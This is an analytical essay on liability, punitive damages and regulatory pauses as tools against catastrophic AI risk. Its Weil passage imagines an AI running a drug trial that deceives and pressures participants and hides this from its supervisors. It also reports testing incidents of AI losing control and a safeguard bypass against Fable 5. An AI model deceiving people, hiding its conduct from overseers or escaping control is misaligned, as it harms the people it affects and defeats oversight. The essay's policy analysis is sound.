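A company takes the right amount of care if it can pay for all the harm it might cause. If the harm would exceed its assets, it takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none.

The harm from a catastrophe could easily exceed even a frontier developer's assets. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Suppose a model like Anthropic's helped someone start an epidemic that killed a million people. At $10 million per life, a little less than US agencies typically use when they weigh safety rules, the harm would be $10 trillion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion would stop spending on safety once another dollar reduced its expected liability by less than a dollar, although that dollar would still prevent nearly $7 of expected harm.

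#### Strict liability or negligence?

The legal rule affects how badly the cap distorts the decision. A company under strict liability pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell showed that a company with limited assets has a stronger incentive to be careful under negligence, because reasonable care frees it from liability.

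For example, suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would cut the risk of the $10 trillion epidemic from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The developer can lose at most $1.5 trillion.

| | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Saving | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Developer under strict liability | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
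| Developer under negligence | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion | Yes |

The result for negligence assumes that a court would know afterwards that reasonable care included this safeguard, which is a strong assumption for frontier AI. Law professor Gabriel Weil objects in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) that negligence would only make developers adopt "well-established safety practices", while strict liability would also reward them for inventing better ones. Both arguments seem right. Negligence works better for safeguards that experts already agree on, and strict liability works better for research into new ones, as long as the developer can pay for the harm.

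The $1.5 trillion is also a high estimate of what a developer can lose in court, because much of a company's market value would vanish after such a disaster even if nobody sued. Customers would leave, and governments might shut the company down. Victims could collect even less. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public and could receive up to $118 billion from the sale of shares. Even if victims received all of this money before any supplier with a contract was paid, a million bereaved families would get about $250,000 each.

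A GDPR fine would cover even less of the harm, because its cap depends on the company's turnover, not the damage it does. A $1.4 billion fine would be 0.014% of the $10 trillion in harm.

#### Weil's answer: punish the near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. His solution is to make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it. His example works as follows:

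1. An AI system that is running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. It harms 100 participants, at $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.
2. The court finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion.
3. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so the developer pays for the whole risk.

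The same method would greatly increase the amount at stake in California's case over the Hugging Face attack. If a court decided that OpenAI's testing had created even a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost would be $100 million, which is 250 times the $400,000 that California could collect for 80 losses of control.

Current law makes very large awards of punitive damages very difficult to obtain. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. The punitive damages in his example are 200 times larger, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. California judges consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's worth when they set civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, but they can't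 go above $2,500 per violation.

It is also unclear how a jury would arrive at 0.2%, and doubling that estimate would add $2 billion to the damages. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury at least sees how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but a jury has to turn its estimate into a sum of money, while a regulator can act on a rough sense that a risk is too high.

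Weil acknowledges that his proposal does little if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first. The incidents of 2026 suggest that loss of control produces near misses, since OpenAI counted more than 80 incidents in testing. A biological attack might give no such warning. If a terrorist group failed to make a pathogen because a chatbot misled it, the failure would be unlikely to lead to a lawsuit against the developer.

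Insurance could partly fill the gap. Weil also wants developers to buy liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, a position he still held in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer that couldn't convince an insurer, or raise enough capital to cover itself, could not deploy the model. Shavell's analysis suggests that this works well only if insurers can see how careful a company is. If they can't tell good safety testing from bad, they have to charge careful and careless companies the same, and insured companies may take less care. Shavell (2005) points out that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets has a different drawback, because it also keeps out poorer companies whose work would be worth the risk.

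### Did pauses slow the frontier?

The pauses that privacy authorities obtained mostly affected local products and data. Meta kept releasing Llama models while it could not train on European posts, and Europeans often got the most capable models on the same day as Americans. There is no public sign that a privacy authority has delayed a frontier model worldwide.

The US government did so in June 2026, using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes this as their first use to control access to an AI model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives most of the dates:

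- **12 June:** The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- **13 June:** Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.
- **26 June:** The department allowed a group of trusted American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5.
- **30 June:** The department lifted its restrictions.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The US order on access to Anthropic's Mythos model covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Anthropic shut out all its customers to be sure of complying. Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted longer, but it didn't affect users outside Italy, and people in the country could get around it with a VPN. The US government could get the model removed everywhere because it had power over the company itself.

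The order also led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's protections and make it look for weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that a less capable model answers the blocked requests instead. This development change was aimed directly at cyber misuse and took less than three weeks. None of the privacy cases has led to anything comparable.

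But the ban may not have made the world much safer. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's tests found that several other models could do the same, including older Claude models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, an attacker could have used one of those models throughout the ban.

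The order probably did not slow frontier development much either. Chatham House argues that clamping down just before release "doesn't control or slow down the frontier of development". The reported terms did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. The most direct effect on development came from the ban on use by foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. For two weeks, some people who might have tested or improved Mythos 5 were not allowed to use it. The letter of 26 June restored their access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

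The ban could still have been expensive. The growth rate Dina reports suggests that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion per 18 days. If the two models would have brought in a fifth of that, and customers bought nothing else from Anthropic, the shutdown cost about $460 million, or 27 times Italy's fine. This estimate is probably too high, because many customers could have used Anthropic's other models. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (FutureSearch, 2026) estimates that the ban barely changed the company's likely value but made very bad outcomes more probable.

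Such power is open to abuse and error. The administration had just issued an executive order that made pre-release testing voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the resulting system as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. A company can hardly prepare, as it could for a known test, for a letter that arrives after launch and takes effect at once. The episode therefore shows how strong a real constraint is, but it is a poor model for safety regulation.

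### Does enforcement prepare regulators for larger risks?

Enforcement might still reduce catastrophic risk later if it teaches regulators how AI developers work. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, argued in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In a *New York Times* essay that year, she warned against repeating the early days of social media, when governments held back until a few companies and their business models had become entrenched. On this view, authorities should use existing laws while they can still influence the industry.

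Some researchers reject a sharp line between present harms and catastrophes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2024 that an AI catastrophe could build up gradually. In her account, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure systems and loss of trust, could weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. If she is right, a case about deceptive chatbots can also reduce catastrophic risk by removing one of these smaller harms.

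This argument is plausible for slow political and economic decline but weaker for a pathogen, which could kill just as many people in a society with excellent privacy law. The case for building up institutions does not depend on this argument, because a regulator could use skills learned from small cases on an unrelated large one.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known argument for a different approach in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons why ordinary after-the-fact law is not enough:

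- "Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly", so a developer may not know what it is releasing.
- It is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
- Capabilities spread, through theft, copying or open release, and nobody can call them back.

Anderljung and his co-authors proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and possibly licences for the most capable models. Anderljung's later article with van der Merwe and Ramakrishnan gave liability a supporting role, as a "gap-filler" until such rules exist, according to Weil's summary. Weil disagrees, arguing that a regulator who writes rules in advance must estimate the same risks as a court, but earlier and with less information. He also thinks that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could currently guarantee safety.

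For catastrophic misuse, Anderljung and colleagues have the better argument, because more information after the event is of little use if the event kills a million people. The ignorance Weil points to is still a serious problem for anyone writing rules, and the best reason to care about what regulators learn from enforcement. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments begin with broad principles and close supervision, then write more specific rules as they learn what works. That approach needs officials who can read a developer's test results and notice what is missing.

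#### What have regulators gained so far?

Documents are the most useful gain from enforcement. Bonta's office learned of OpenAI's 80 losses of control through an investigation under general law, and a legislature could use that figure to write a rule on containment. The FTC may hold much more, but it must generally keep such records confidential. Canada's commissioners had no access to OpenAI's systems, and their case shows how little a regulator can learn when a company refuses access.

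Regulators' expertise is harder to measure. Ireland's privacy authority has reviewed some 180 AI products, and its staff must know far more about language models than they did in 2021. But they have practised looking for personal data, not testing whether a model will help with weapons. The researchers who tested Anthropic's safeguards for the US government came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that specialises in AI, not from a privacy or consumer-protection agency. Expertise can also lose its value when an agency's leaders change course, as the FTC's did over Rytr.

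**Precedents** have helped the companies more than the regulators. A Cross-Border Data Forum author recalls an official at another European authority saying, shortly after Italy fined OpenAI, that the authority's own decision on the company was ready and about to be published. More than a year later, no decision on ChatGPT's launch had followed. The Rome court that annulled Italy's fine set a precedent about which authority may act. The legal scholars Christakis and Monga, quoted by PPC Land, fear that nobody may now be able to punish what OpenAI did before it had a European office, because Italy lost its powers and Ireland may never have had any over that period. They think other foreign developers could copy OpenAI by opening a European office while a case is pending.

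A victory for California could set a much more valuable precedent than a ruling on cookies or training data, because it would establish that a court can supervise how a developer tests its models.

### What are the side effects?

Regulators' requests can take safety staff away from their work, though companies don't publish which staff answer them. Lawyers and privacy teams can handle most questions about notices and opt-outs, but only the people who ran the tests can answer questions about escaped agents or safety tests. If 20 of a developer's 200 safety researchers spent a month on such a request, the company would lose less than 1% of the team's work for the year. But a tenth of the team would be missing that month, which would do much more harm just before a launch. Regulators could limit the disruption by asking for existing records before they ask for new analysis.

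Privacy rules can favour big companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The number of suppliers they used recovered by the end of 2018.

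The cost of complying with privacy law probably does little to reduce the number of frontier developers, because it is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars they need for computing power. It matters more for small businesses that build products on other companies' models. Even if there were fewer frontier developers, it is unclear whether this would increase catastrophic risk. They might feel less pressure to rush, and regulators could watch them more easily, but each would have more political and economic power.

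The best example of political backlash is the response to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food. The unfairness test the agency adopted after that backlash still limits what it can do about a dangerous AI model, because the test makes it hard to act against an unlikely catastrophe.

The FTC may be taking a similar risk with its proposed policy on the accuracy of AI answers. Techdirt complains that the proposal does not identify any deceived consumers. If Congress responded by narrowing the FTC's authority over AI, the agency could lose its investigation of safety incidents over an unrelated argument about biased chatbots. In Europe, worries about competitiveness probably contributed more to the proposed GDPR changes than any case against a developer did.

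Safety rules provoke resistance too. Chatham House reports that the June executive order first gave the government 90 days to test new models before release, and that the administration reportedly cut this to 30 after lobbying. Developers can also suffer for being cautious. Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026). The risk is plausible, even though companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such filings, because the Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An agency with wide discretion over AI could use that discretion against the developer whose warnings its political leaders most dislike.

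Tighter regulation may shift business towards less accountable developers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that stricter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). After the June order, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that the message to foreign customers was not to build their future on American AI. Commentators cited by Constellation Research predicted that Chinese models would overtake more cautious American ones.

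The sales figures do not show such a shift yet. In the quarter after the ban, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% and OpenAI's by almost 50%. Anthropic had grown much faster in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to how its models compared with its rivals'. Total revenue could hide losses abroad, and large customers take longer than three months to change suppliers.

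If customers did move, safety could suffer considerably. A bank in Milan that was tired of legal uncertainty might download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. The model's developer could not monitor how the bank used it, and neither the FTC nor a state attorney general could easily obtain the developer's testing records.
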